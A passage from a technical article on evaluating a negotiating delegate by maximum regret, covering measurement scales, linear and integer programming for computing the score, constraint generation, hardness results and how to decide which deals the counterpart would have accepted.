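The next table shows the worst result for each deal on each scale, with the original menu and weights from 0.4 to 0.8.

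| Deal | Utility points | Money | Share of best utility | Share of range | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (signed) | 18 | £2,250 | 23.1% | 0.67 | 2nd |
| B | 9 | £2,250 | 14.3% | 1.00 | 4th |
| C | 27 | £3,375 | 34.6% | 1.00 | 4th |
| N | 23 | £2,875 | 29.5% | 1.00 | 4th |

B is better than A when loss is measured in utility points or as a share of the best utility, A is better when it is measured as a share of the range or by rank, and the two tie in money. The deals and the buyer's statements are the same in every column, so an evaluator who chose the scale after seeing the deal could make the delegate look either good or bad. The evaluator should choose the scale beforehand.

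B's worst case occurs at w = 0.4, where it comes last but all four deals lie within 9 points of each other. This counts as a complete failure when the loss is measured as a share of the range, but the loss is small in utility points because the buyer would have been fairly content with any of the deals. A's worst case occurs at w = 0.8, where the deals span 27 points and the choice matters more.

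The tie in money arises because measuring loss in money assumes that a pound matters equally under every weight, whereas measuring it in utility points assumes that the gap between the worst and best possible deals does. A buyer with w = 0.4 cares half as much about each pound, relative to that gap, as a buyer with w = 0.8, so making up for B's 9 points takes as large a refund as making up for A's 18. The buyer's statements about the trade-off between price and delivery don't favour either assumption. For a firm with a budget, money is probably the easier scale to defend, and it answers the procurement clients' question about how much money they missed out on.

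### Dividing by the range

Flanigan and Si use a version of the range scale to measure the effect of making people choose when they are undecided. In their simulations, a program learns a person's weights from such choices and then selects one of five candidates in each new case. The loss is how much worse its selection is than the best candidate under the person's true weights. Flanigan and Si divide the largest loss in any case by the largest gap between the best and worst candidates in any case.

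They compared three ways in which people might resolve their indecision:

| How an undecided person chooses | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important priority that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is also expressed as a share of the typical range. A program that does almost perfectly on average can still make a serious mistake in one case, and the coin-tossers have the lowest average loss but not the lowest worst-case loss.

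These figures give the worst case among the decisions under the true weights, which Flanigan and Si know because they wrote them. A delegate's maximum regret differs because the evaluator has one decision and looks for the worst case among the possible weights.

The evaluator's choice of denominator would also change the result for the buyer. The table of five scales divides each loss by the range at the same weight. If the evaluator instead divides the largest loss at any weight by the largest range at any weight, which is 27, A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33, so B is ahead again. "Normalised by the range" therefore doesn't specify a scale unless the evaluator says which range.

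### What happens when the units change

The regret ratio comes from research on choosing a few items to show from a large database. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010) describes a car buyer, Alice, who wants high fuel economy and high horsepower. Her utility is 0.2 times the miles per gallon plus 0.8 times the horsepower. If she sees only a Toyota Prius and a Honda Civic, her best option is the Prius, with a utility of 117.4. The best car in the database has a utility of 165.4. Her regret is the difference, 48, which has no recognisable unit. Dividing it by 165.4 gives a regret ratio of 0.29, which means she gets about 71% of the utility she could have had.

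Alice's weights are unknown, so Nanongkai and colleagues propose the *k-regret query*, which picks the k items that minimize the largest regret ratio over all linear utility functions with non-negative weights. They prove that multiplying any attribute by a positive number leaves this largest ratio unchanged for every possible short list, so it doesn't matter whether the database records miles per gallon or kilometres per litre. Any weights in the old units can be rescaled to give every car the same utility in the new units, and the rescaled weights are still non-negative.

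The proof doesn't automatically apply to a delegate, because the principal's statements have ruled out some of the weights. If someone halves all the delivery scores in the buyer's example but leaves the range for w at 0.4 to 0.8, B becomes the best deal at every weight in the range, and its regret ratio falls from 14.3% to zero. The evaluator has to convert the buyer's weights along with the scores, because otherwise the old range will represent different preferences.

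The proof also doesn't cover a change in the zero point. Negotiators often measure a deal by its gain over no deal, which means subtracting the utility of N from every outcome's utility. At w = 0.8, the best possible gain is 23 points and A misses 18 of them, or 78%. At w = 0.4, the best possible gain is 8 points and B misses 9, or 113%, because B is worse than no deal. A now has the lower maximum ratio, although B had the lower one when the evaluator measured from zero. Moving the zero point doesn't change differences in utility points.

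Nanongkai and colleagues also prove upper limits on the ratio. With two attributes, some list of k items always keeps it to 1/k or less, so a well-chosen list of ten cars can give every such user at least 90% of their best possible utility. They point out that no limit exists when the list has fewer items than there are attributes. A delegate signs one deal covering several issues, so it has no such guarantee.

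### Counting places instead of points

In *On Finding Rank Regret Representatives* (2022), Asudeh, Das and colleagues object that a utility score is often a "made up" number that users can't interpret, and that dividing one such number by another only partly helps. In their example, the highest rating on a magazine's list of 100 top wines is 98. A wine rated 92 has a regret ratio of only 6 / 98, about 6%, but more than half the wines on the list are rated higher. They propose *rank-regret*, the lowest position that the best item on a short list can take under any allowed weights. For a single deal, this is the "lowest rank" in the table of five scales.

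Asudeh and colleagues say that rescaling the attributes can change the regret ratio significantly but leaves rank-regret the same. This is compatible with the proof by Nanongkai and colleagues, because multiplying an attribute by a constant doesn't affect the largest regret ratio over all non-negative weights, but moving its zero point can, and the usual ways of normalising data often move it. Neither change affects rank, since moving an attribute's zero point adds the same amount to every item's utility. If the range of weights is restricted, though, rank stays the same only when the weights are converted to match the new scale. Without that conversion, B's lowest rank in the example with halved delivery scores would jump from fourth to first.

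Rank can also make a small loss look large. If the seller would have accepted twenty other contracts, each a few pounds cheaper than the signed one, the signed deal ranks 21st even though the principal has lost almost nothing. Asudeh and colleagues accept that neither rank nor score is always the better measure. They think ranks suit universities, which compete with each other, and scores suit credit ratings, because one borrower's reliability doesn't depend on another's. A contract is like a credit rating in this respect, because its value to the buyer depends on its terms, not on how many slightly better contracts the delegate could have signed.

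## How is the score computed?

After choosing a consistent set U, a menu and a scale, the evaluator computes the score by finding the witness, which is the alternative and utility function that together make the signed deal's loss largest. The difficulty depends mainly on the menu. Ordinary linear programming is enough if the evaluator can list the alternatives, but if there are millions of possible deals, a computer has to find the witness without trying them all. The examples here measure loss in utility points.

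### A menu short enough to list

A *linear program* maximises a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear inequalities. Comparing the signed deal with one alternative is a problem of this kind. If the signed deal has fixed scores x₁, …, xₙ on n issues and the alternative has fixed scores y₁, …, yₙ, the unknowns are the weights:

maximise w₁(y₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ)

subject to w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, no negative weights, and the principal's own inequalities

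The result is the pairwise regret of the signed deal against that alternative. The evaluator solves one such program for each alternative and keeps the largest result. The buyer's example has only one unknown, w, which must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. For deal A, the evaluator maximises 60w − 30 against B, 15 − 30w against C and the constant −5 against N. The maxima are the pairwise regrets found earlier: 18 at w = 0.8, 3 at w = 0.4 and −5 at any weight.

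At w = 0.8, B is worth 78 and A is worth 60, so the score is at least 18. Showing that it is no higher takes an argument that covers every weight. For B, multiplying the buyer's limit w ≤ 0.8 by 60 gives 60w ≤ 48, so B's advantage over A, 60w − 30, can't exceed 18. Linear programming software finds multipliers like this 60 automatically.

The multipliers also show which of the principal's statements the score depends on. A's score falls by 0.6 for each percentage point the buyer lowers the 80% limit, until the limit reaches 55%, where A's regret relative to C equals its regret relative to B. The 40% limit has a multiplier of zero in the comparison with B, so a small change to it leaves the score at 18. An evaluator who can ask the buyer to confirm only one number should choose the 80% limit.

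Braziunas and Boutilier computed regret for a database of 186 apartments by comparing them in pairs. Scoring one apartment takes 185 comparisons. Finding the minimax regret by comparing every apartment with every other would take 34,410, but they avoided most of these by testing promising apartments against a short, growing list of strong alternatives. In practice, this made the work grow in proportion to the size of the database instead of its square.

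Linear programming stops working if the evaluator has to multiply two unknowns. This happens when the scores are uncertain as well as the weights, as in the earlier case where A's delivery date was worth between 55 and 70. If d is the unknown delivery score, A's utility is 60w + (1 − w)d. One way round the problem is to treat the whole product (1 − w)d as a single unknown, z, which is the number of points that delivery contributes to A. The limits on d become

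55(1 − w) ≤ z ≤ 70(1 − w)

and these are linear in w and z. B's advantage over A is now 30 − z. Its largest value is 19, at w = 0.8 and z = 11, which is the score given earlier for this case.

Braziunas and Boutilier use another method when the utility is a weighted sum with one term for each group of issues. It works if each statement about the values inside a group involves only that group. Since the weights are never negative, the local values that make the loss largest are the same whatever the weights are. They find these values first, with a small linear program for each group, and then hold them constant while looking for the worst weights.

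### Checking only the corners

A's largest losses against B and C occur at the ends of the buyer's range because a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. With more issues, U becomes a shape with flat sides, called a *polytope*, and a linear function over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. The evaluator can therefore find the best deal at each corner and subtract the signed deal's utility from the best deal's. For the buyer, the corners are w = 0.4 and w = 0.8. The best deals there are worth 63 and 78, and A is worth 60 at both, so the losses are 3 and 18.

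Suppose the parties also negotiate a warranty, and the buyer says only that price matters at least as much as delivery and delivery at least as much as the warranty. The set of possible weights is now a triangle with three corners. If the warranties in A, B, C and N score 40, 20, 90 and 50, the utilities are:

| Weights on price, delivery and warranty | A | B | C | N | Loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
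| 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 90 | 45 | 55 | 30 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 70 | 53.3 | 16.7 |

A's maximum regret is 30, and the witness is B with all the weight on price.

A complete ranking of n issues by importance always leaves n corners, so this method is quick even for long contracts. It is much slower when many values each have their own lower and upper limits. With 20 such values, every combination of lowest and highest values is a corner, which gives 1,048,576 corners. In their work on undefined words such as "safe", Boutilier and colleagues warn that the number of corners can grow exponentially. Linear programming software doesn't need to list them all. It moves towards better solutions and stops when its multipliers prove that no better one exists.

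The corner rule also holds when loss is measured in money or as a share of the best utility, but it can fail when loss is measured by rank or as a share of the range. For example, a deal might rank second at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.8, behind a different alternative each time, but third at w = 0.6, where both alternatives are better. An evaluator who uses ranks also has to check values of w between the corners.

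### A menu too large to list

Ten issues with five possible values each allow almost ten million deals, and twenty such issues allow about 95 trillion. For menus of this size, Boutilier and colleagues use an *integer program*, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In their program, these unknowns are all 0 or 1 and specify which value the witness has on each issue.

The score is easiest to compute when the principal's statements give each possible term of the contract its own range of values and no statement links one term to another. Suppose a buyer's delegate has signed a contract for a machine at a price fixed in advance, with delivery in three weeks, a three-year warranty and payment on delivery.

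| Issue | Term | Lowest value | Highest value | Most the buyer could lose by not having this term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 week | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Delivery | 3 weeks (signed) | 20 | 28 | 0 |
| Delivery | 6 weeks | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Warranty | 1 year | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Warranty | 3 years (signed) | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Payment | On delivery (signed) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment | After 60 days | 6 | 15 | 15 |

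The last column is the highest value of the term minus the lowest value of the signed term on the same issue. For one-week delivery, it is 40 − 20 = 20. If both deals have the same term, the loss on that issue is zero. The three-year warranty, for example, is worth the same to the buyer in either deal, whatever that value is. Ignoring this can inflate the score considerably. The signed deal is worth at least 30, and the same deal with one-week delivery is worth at most 69. Subtracting these totals gives 39, but the buyer could lose at most 20 by having the signed deal instead of the one with one-week delivery.

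The pairwise regret against any alternative is the sum of the entries for its terms. If the seller would have accepted every combination, the worst alternative would have one-week delivery and payment after 60 days, and the score would be 35. Suppose, however, that the seller would never have agreed to both. The integer program then has an unknown for each term, which is 1 if the alternative includes that term and 0 if it doesn't. With d for delivery, g for the warranty and p for payment, it is

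maximise 20d₁ − 10d₆ − 5g₁ + 15p₆₀

subject to d₁ + d₃ + d₆ = 1, g₁ + g₃ = 1, p₀ + p₆₀ = 1 and d₁ + p₆₀ ≤ 1

The three equations give the alternative exactly one term on each issue, and the inequality excludes the combination the seller would have refused. The solution is d₁ = g₃ = p₀ = 1, so the witness has one-week delivery and otherwise matches the signed deal. The score is 20.

This program has seven unknowns for a menu of ten deals, so it saves little. But the number of unknowns grows only with the number of terms, so ten issues with five values each need 50 unknowns for almost ten million deals. The same method works for groups of issues, with one unknown for each combination of values in a group. The loss from a group is zero only if the two deals agree on every issue in it. Boutilier and colleagues used 160 local values to model a choice among about 48 million possible houses.

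With separate ranges, the evaluator knows the worst utility function before the search. That function gives every term in the signed deal its lowest value and every other term its highest. Under this function, the signed deal is worth 30 and the best deal the seller would have accepted is worth 50. Scoring a deal is therefore no harder than finding the best deal for a principal whose utility function is completely known.

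### When a statement links several terms

A comparison between whole deals rules out this shortcut. Suppose the buyer says, "I would rather get the machine in three weeks and pay after 60 days than get it in one week and pay on delivery." With the same warranty in both deals, this means

u(3 weeks) + u(60 days) ≥ u(1 week) + u(on delivery)

The ranges in the table don't narrow, but the utility function that produced the loss of 20 is no longer consistent with what the buyer has said, because it gives 20 + 15 = 35 on the left of the inequality and 40 + 0 = 40 on the right. The inequality limits the advantage of one-week over three-week delivery to the advantage of paying later, which is at most 15. The score therefore falls from 20 to 15.

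The computer now has to choose the alternative and the utility function together. Let Uₜ be the unknown value of term t, and let Iₜ be 1 if the alternative includes that term and 0 otherwise. The maximum regret of the signed deal is the largest possible value of

(sum of Uₜ × Iₜ over all terms t) − (sum of Uₜ over the terms of the signed deal)

This again multiplies two unknowns. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new unknown, Yₜ, and add two inequalities:

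Yₜ ≤ Hₜ × Iₜ

Yₜ ≤ Uₜ

Here Hₜ is any fixed number at least as large as Uₜ can be. Suppose H is 40 for one-week delivery and the utility function under consideration gives it a value of 35. If the alternative includes one-week delivery, the two limits on Y are 40 and 35, and Y becomes 35 because the program is maximising. If the alternative doesn't include it, the first limit is zero, so Y is zero. Y equals the product in both cases, so the program doesn't have to multiply unknowns. The result is a *mixed integer program*, in which only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it.

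The substitution requires that no term has a negative value. If a term were worth −5 and the alternative left it out, the second inequality would still force Y down to −5, and the program would subtract 5 points for a term the alternative doesn't include. Boutilier and colleagues mention generalising the inequalities with a lower limit on the values. Alternatively, the evaluator can add the same constant to the value of every term on an issue. Each deal has exactly one term per issue, so this doesn't change any loss.

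Products can also appear with a minus sign. If the buyer gets extra utility from "prompt" delivery but hasn't defined the word, both the size of this bonus and whether the signed deal qualifies for it may be unknown. The product of these two unknowns is part of the signed deal's utility, which the program subtracts, so maximising the loss pushes the product down. Boutilier and colleagues' work on undefined words therefore gives such products lower limits instead of upper ones.

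### Finding the minimax regret

An evaluator who also wants the excess regret needs the minimax regret of the menu. This is harder to compute because it requires finding the deal whose worst loss is smallest, and calculating each deal's worst loss is itself a search. The corresponding integer program has a constraint for every alternative in the menu.

Boutilier and colleagues avoid writing out all of these constraints by using *constraint generation*, which adds them one at a time as they are needed. Each constraint comes from a possible witness. The procedure has four steps:

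1. Start a list with any one possible witness.
2. Find the deal whose largest loss against the witnesses on the list is smallest. This loss is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because considering more witnesses can only increase a deal's largest loss.
3. Compute that deal's true maximum regret. This is an upper bound on the minimax regret, since the deal itself achieves it.
4. Stop if the two bounds are equal. Otherwise, add the witness from step 3 to the list and go back to step 2.

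For the buyer's original four deals, suppose the list starts with C at w = 0.4.

| Round | Witnesses on the list | Deal found in step 2 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C at w = 0.4 | C | 0 | 27 |
| 2 | C at w = 0.4; B at w = 0.8 | B | 9 | 9 |

In the first round, C has no loss against itself, so its maximum regret appears to be 0. Its true maximum regret is 27, with B at w = 0.8 as the witness. Once that witness is on the list, the largest losses are 18 for A, 9 for B, 27 for C and 23 for N. B's true maximum regret is also 9, so the procedure ends without needing to add A or N to the list.

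The procedure always finishes, but in the worst case it needs every constraint. Boutilier and colleagues suggest ways to save time. In the early rounds, step 2 can use any deal that leads to a useful new witness, instead of finding the best deal against the list. If the principal later answers another question, the new calculation can start from the old list.

They also describe a way to write the whole problem as a single program without listing every alternative. Its size depends on how closely the issues are linked by shared utility groups and by rules about which combinations are possible. They found that constraint generation was usually much faster, though its guarantees are weaker.

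### How long it took in 2006, and why it can be hard

Boutilier and colleagues tested constraint generation on two realistic problems using 3.0 GHz PCs and a commercial solver, CPLEX 9.0.

| Problem | Possible configurations | Uncertain local values | Constraints generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a car | 61,917,360,000 | 435 | 63 | 15 seconds |
| Buying a house | 47,775,744 | 160 | 7 | 0.48 seconds |

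These times are for finding the minimax regret, not for scoring a single deal. The car-rental experiment averaged about a quarter of a second per round of constraint generation. Each round includes one maximum-regret calculation, so scoring one deal took only part of that time. Both experiments used separate ranges for the local values, which is the easier kind of uncertainty.

The times are only rough magnitudes. *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion*, an earlier conference paper by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, reported 40 seconds for the cars and 2 seconds for the houses, with seven constraints for each. A year after the 2006 article, Braziunas and Boutilier needed about one second for a car-rental problem of similar size, but they had divided the utility function into 13 groups instead of 36.

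The score is also faster to compute when the principal has said more about their preferences. When Boutilier and colleagues generated random ranges of different widths, the running time and the number of constraints fell exponentially as the ranges narrowed, because a few configurations became clearly better than the rest. In another set of random problems, those with 10 issues needed an average of 7 constraints out of 278,864, and those with 30 issues needed an average of 47 out of about 28 quadrillion. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of issues.

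No one should expect a method that is fast for every menu, because minimax regret is hard to compute for many kinds of problems. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, study the case where each element of a solution has a separate range of possible values. They prove that the minimax regret problem is then complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for a large class of underlying problems, including over 50 for which this was not known before.

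The first level, NP, contains questions of the form "is there a solution that passes this test?", where the test itself is quick. Asking whether some deal has a maximum regret of at most 9 adds a second layer, because the test must confirm that the loss is at most 9 for every alternative and every utility function. A problem that is complete for the second level is as hard as any question of this two-layer form. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about how these levels relate, an integer program of manageable size can't express such a problem exactly. Grüne and colleagues give this as the reason exact methods rely on programs of exponential size, like the one with a constraint for every alternative.

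One problem in the class is the *knapsack problem*, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. A delegate faces a similar choice if it must pick from a long list of optional services without exceeding a budget. If the services have separate ranges of values, scoring the package it chose takes one search for the best package under a known utility function, as with the machine. That search can also be hard, but it has only one layer, while finding the package with the lowest maximum regret has two.

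The hardness result concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it is compatible with the short computation times for cars and houses. Many contracts are also too small for the hardness to matter. A contract with five issues and five values for each has only 3,125 possible deals, and an ordinary computer can quickly solve a small linear program for each deal.

### What an approximate answer can establish

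If an exact calculation takes too long, the evaluator can still bound the score. The simplest method is to sample utility functions at random from U, find the best deal under each, and report the largest loss. This gives a lower bound, because the sample may miss the worst function. The buyer's maximum loss from A is 18, but the estimate averages about 15.8 with ten random weights between 0.4 and 0.8, and about 17.8 with a hundred.

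Sampling works less well when many values are uncertain. Suppose a loss is the sum of 20 separate amounts, each anywhere from 0 to 1. The maximum is 20, but a random sample gives 10 on average, and even the largest of a thousand samples is usually only about 14, because very few samples have all 20 amounts near their maximum. Sampling only the corners, where each amount is either 0 or 1, raises the largest of a thousand to about 17, still well short of 20.

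The errors always favour the delegate, but by different amounts for different deals. If the evaluator samples weights of 0.42, 0.5 and 0.56, the largest losses are 3.6 for A and 7.2 for B. The true scores are 18 and 9, so this sample wrongly ranks A above B.

Stopping the search for a witness early also gives a lower bound on the score. In the machine example with separate ranges, a program that stopped after finding only the alternative with payment after 60 days would report a loss of 15, when the true score is 20. Each such bound comes with an alternative and a utility function, so anyone can verify it with a few sums.

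An upper bound comes from a *relaxation*, which makes the problem easier by allowing more possibilities than really exist. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so the result is at least as large as the true score. One common relaxation lets the 0-or-1 unknowns take fractional values. Suppose the seller of the machine could also have offered free training, worth up to 12 points, but would have improved the signed deal in only one way: faster delivery, later payment or training. If the evaluator writes this as three inequalities, one for each pair of improvements, the relaxed program can take half of each, for a total of

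½ × 20 + ½ × 15 + ½ × 12 = 23.5

No real contract includes half of each, and the true score is still 20. If the evaluator instead writes one inequality requiring the three unknowns to add up to at most 1, the relaxed program also gives 20. Two correct descriptions of the same menu can therefore give different upper bounds.

Another relaxation enlarges U to a box by keeping only the range of each value and ignoring statements that link values. After the buyer compares faster delivery with later payment, this relaxation gives the machine contract a score of 20, while the true score is 15. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar box around the weights that remain possible to get a quick upper limit on how far apart those weights can be.

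Integer programming software normally keeps a lower and an upper bound on the maximum regret while it runs, so an evaluator who stops it early should report both. If the bounds are 15 and 23.5, the deal fails a test that requires a maximum regret below 10 and passes one that allows 25. To test the deal against a limit of 20, the evaluator has to let the program run longer.

Excess regret needs more care because it is the score minus the minimax regret, and both have to be computed. Stopping constraint generation early may leave only a lower bound on the minimax regret, and subtracting that bound from the score makes the delegate look worse than it was. After the first round in the buyer's example, the minimax regret could have been as low as 0, so A's excess regret could have been as high as 18. The second round showed that A's excess regret was 9.

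Rough answers are more acceptable for choosing the next question to ask the principal than for scoring a deal, because a poor question wastes a little of the principal's time, whereas the score is the evaluator's final verdict. In simulations of the car-rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues found that questions based on five seconds of calculation reduced regret almost as well as those based on the full calculation, which took 83 seconds per question on average.

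Bounds on the score also apply only to the menu used to compute them. Zilberstein and colleagues define maximum regret as Boutilier and colleagues do, but they estimate people's weights directly, partly because the set of feasible transplant policies changes over time. An accurate estimate of the weights remains useful after such a change, when a regret bound generally no longer holds. An evaluator who scores a delegate over many negotiations can reuse the inequalities that describe the principal, but has to repeat the search for each new menu.

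## Which deals were available to the delegate?

A program that helps people rent a car can take the available options from the rental firm's list. In the problems that Boutilier and colleagues solved, the customer could have any configuration that obeyed the rules about which features could go together. A deal in a negotiation also needs the counterpart's consent, and an evaluator seldom has a list of every deal the counterpart would have accepted.

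The set of available deals affects the score even with only the buyer's four deals. A scores 18 only because B is counted as available. If the seller would have refused B, the witness is C at w = 0.4 and A scores only 3, although the contract and the buyer's statements are the same.

### Five possible menus

An evaluator can compare the signed deal with every combination of terms, the deals the seller would have accepted, the efficient deals among those, the offers made during the talks, or the no-deal option alone. The table gives the maximum regret of each deal on each of these menus. In the table's example, the seller would have accepted A, B or C, but only A and C came up in the talks. N (no deal) is on every menu because the buyer could always walk away.

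| Menu | What the evaluator has to know | A | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of terms | The issues and their possible values | 40 | 46 | 49 | 45 |
| Deals the seller would have accepted | How the seller would have answered offers that nobody made | 18 | 9 | 27 | 23 |
| Efficient deals among those | The same, and what each deal is worth to the seller | 18 | 9 | 27 | 23 |
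| Offers made during the talks | The transcript | 3 | – | 9 | 8 |
| No deal | The outside offer | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Building the menu from every combination of terms requires no knowledge of the seller. But the menu then includes a contract with the lowest price and the fastest delivery, which scores 100 on both issues and which hardly any seller would sign. That contract is the best alternative under every weight, so a deal's maximum regret is 100 minus its lowest possible utility. Maximum regret therefore ranks the deals in the same order as Wald's rule, and it no longer compares A with a deal the delegate could have had.

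The deals the seller would have accepted are the ones the delegate could have obtained, which is the argument for using them, but they are also the hardest to identify.

A deal is efficient if no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. Limiting the menu to efficient deals leaves the score unchanged. For any weight, take the deal the buyer would like best among those the seller would accept. If another deal were better for the seller and no worse for the buyer, the seller would accept that one too. So at least one of the buyer's best acceptable deals is always efficient. The menu still has to exclude deals the seller would reject. The contract that scores 100 on both issues is efficient, because any change to it would hurt the buyer, so a menu of all efficient deals gives A a score of 40 again.

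The missing preferences also affect which deals are efficient. Suppose the seller would make a profit of £20,000 from A, £12,000 from B and £16,000 from C. At w = 0.4, B is inefficient because both sides would do better with A. At w = 0.8, B is efficient and C is not.

Comparing a deal with N alone shows only whether walking away could have been better. It could have been better than B but not A. Even with N as the only alternative, the outcome of walking away can be uncertain. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) studies parties who know which deals are possible but not what will happen if they fail to agree. If the other supplier might have improved its offer to 62 on both issues, A would score 2.

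### What a bargainer could have earned with hindsight

Economists applied minimax regret to bargaining in the 1980s. *Minimax-regret strategies for bargaining over several variables* (Linhart and Radner, 1989) defines a bargainer's regret as the profit they could have made with hindsight minus the profit they did make. In the paper's model, the buyer and seller submit sealed bids at the same time. They trade at a price halfway between the two bids if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's.

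Suppose a buyer values a machine at £90,000 and knows that the seller will ask for at least £30,000. If the buyer bids £70,000 and the seller asks £30,000, the price is £50,000. A bid of £30,000 would also have succeeded, so the buyer's regret is £20,000. If the seller instead asks slightly more than £70,000, there is no trade, and the buyer misses a profit of almost £20,000. Other bids do worse:

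| Buyer's bid | Largest overpayment | Largest profit missed | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| £70,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| £80,000 | £25,000 | £10,000 | £25,000 |

With a value of v and a lowest possible ask of a, the best bid b makes the two losses equal, so that (b − a)/2 = v − b and

b = (2v + a)/3

This bid is linear in v. Linhart and Radner found a linear strategy of this kind in every case they studied, including bargaining over price and quantity together.

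Linhart (2001), in *Bargaining solutions with non-standard objectives*, gives reasons for minimising maximum regret rather than maximising expected profit. A theory based on expected profit has to assume that the two players start from the same probabilities, and it then produces infinitely many equilibria with no way for them to coordinate on one. Minimising maximum regret gives a single solution.

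Linhart and Radner's buyer knows what the machine is worth but not what the seller will ask. An evaluator of a delegate also does not know what the deal is worth to the principal. The two kinds of regret can be combined, because hindsight about the counterpart determines the menu and the principal's statements determine the consistent set. If the evaluator learns that the seller's ask was £50,000, the menu contains every price from £50,000 upwards.

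The best alternative in hindsight may not resemble the deal that someone made. Athanassoglou, Brams and Sethuraman (2008), in *Minimizing Regret when Dissolving a Partnership*, consider two people who each own half of a business. Both bid for the whole business, and the higher bidder buys the other's half. Suppose one partner values the business at £100,000 and bids £120,000, the other bids £110,000, and the price is set at the average of the two bids. The first partner pays £57,500 for a half worth £50,000, a loss of £7,500. Winning with a slightly lower bid would have saved only about £2,500. But by bidding just under £110,000, the same partner could have sold their own half for almost £55,000 and gained about £5,000, so their regret is £12,500. An evaluator who listed only cheaper purchases would have put the regret at about £2,500.

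### When both sides have regrets

In *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty*, Peters and Bossert (2001) study bargainers who all have minimax-regret preferences and don't know in advance which of several bargaining problems will arise. They look for rules that select an outcome for each problem so that no other set of outcomes would give every bargainer a lower maximum regret.

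Suppose a contract will produce a gain of either £16,000 or £20,000 for a buyer and a seller to divide. One rule gives the buyer everything if the gain is £20,000 and the seller everything if it is £16,000. The buyer's maximum regret is then £16,000 and the seller's is £20,000. Splitting the gain equally in both cases reduces each side's maximum regret to £10,000, so the first rule is inefficient.

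For two bargainers, Peters and Bossert found a class of efficient rules that includes the Raiffa–Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. With more than two bargainers, the only efficient rules are dictatorial (one party always gets its way), unless the preferences are changed to take account of each party's scale of utility.

These rules measure each side's regret from what Bossert and Peters call the *utopia point*, which is each party's best payoff among the deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal. A delegate's score measures only the principal's regret, and it uses the same reference point if the menu contains every deal that would have benefited the counterpart. This is a demanding comparison because the two sides can't both reach their best payoffs. When they divide £20,000, their regrets always add up to £20,000, so a buyer's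 delegate scores zero only if the seller gains nothing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a milder benchmark, an equilibrium between rational bargainers in which the buyer has private information that the seller lacks.

### Finding out what the counterpart would have accepted

A seller may reject a profitable offer in the hope of a better one. In a simulation, the evaluator can look up the rule the seller uses to decide. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in price negotiations against a program whose acceptance rule is known to the evaluator but hidden from the models. The program never accepts a price beyond its private limit. Within that limit, its probability of accepting depends on how good the offer is, how urgently it needs a deal, how close the deadline is and the model's pattern of concessions so far.

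Even a known rule like this doesn't produce a simple list of acceptable deals, because the same price might have a 20% chance of acceptance early in the talks and an 80% chance near the deadline. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a reference strategy that makes the best use of the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 69% of the total gain from trade, the largest share of any model, and 76% of what the reference strategy obtained. Part of the gain it missed was therefore unavailable even to a negotiator who knew the rule.

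Outside a simulation, the evaluator has to estimate what the counterpart would accept. Brzostowski and Kowalczyk (2012), in *Efficient algorithm for estimation of qualitative expected utility in possibilistic case-based reasoning*, do this from a partner's past negotiations, assuming that similar situations may have similar outcomes. They designed the method for choosing whom to negotiate with, but it could also be used to estimate which deals were available. Each deal gets a possibility level from 0 to 1, which can't exceed the similarity between the past situation and the present one, or between the past outcome and the deal. If a deal differs from the past outcome by being easier for the partner, the difference doesn't lower its level, because a partner who would accept the harder terms should accept the easier ones too.

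Suppose the seller once agreed to terms that would score 80 on price and 40 on delivery for the buyer, in a situation whose similarity to the current one is 0.9. Each extra point a deal gives the buyer on either issue lowers the similarity of outcomes on that issue by 0.02, and the deal's level is the lower of the two similarities. B gives the buyer 10 more points on price, so its level is 0.8. C gives 35 more on delivery, so its level is 0.3. If the evaluator admits deals with a level of at least 0.5, the menu includes B and A scores 18. With a cut-off of 0.85, only N remains as an alternative and A scores 0. The evaluator can't determine the cut-off from past contracts, because they show what the seller agreed to but not how much further it would have gone.

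Yes-or-no answers to proposed prices may not reveal which deals were available, even after many negotiations. *A Regret Analysis of Bilateral Trade* (2021) studies an intermediary who repeatedly proposes prices to buyers and sellers, and compares the results with the best fixed price in hindsight. If the buyers' and sellers' values are independent of each other and not too concentrated, total regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. If only one of these conditions holds, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the intermediary may never do as well as the best fixed price.

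### A counterpart that would have responded differently

With sealed bids, the seller chooses its ask without seeing the buyer's bid, so an evaluator can change the bid and keep the ask the same. In a conversation, the seller's answers depend on what the delegate has already said.

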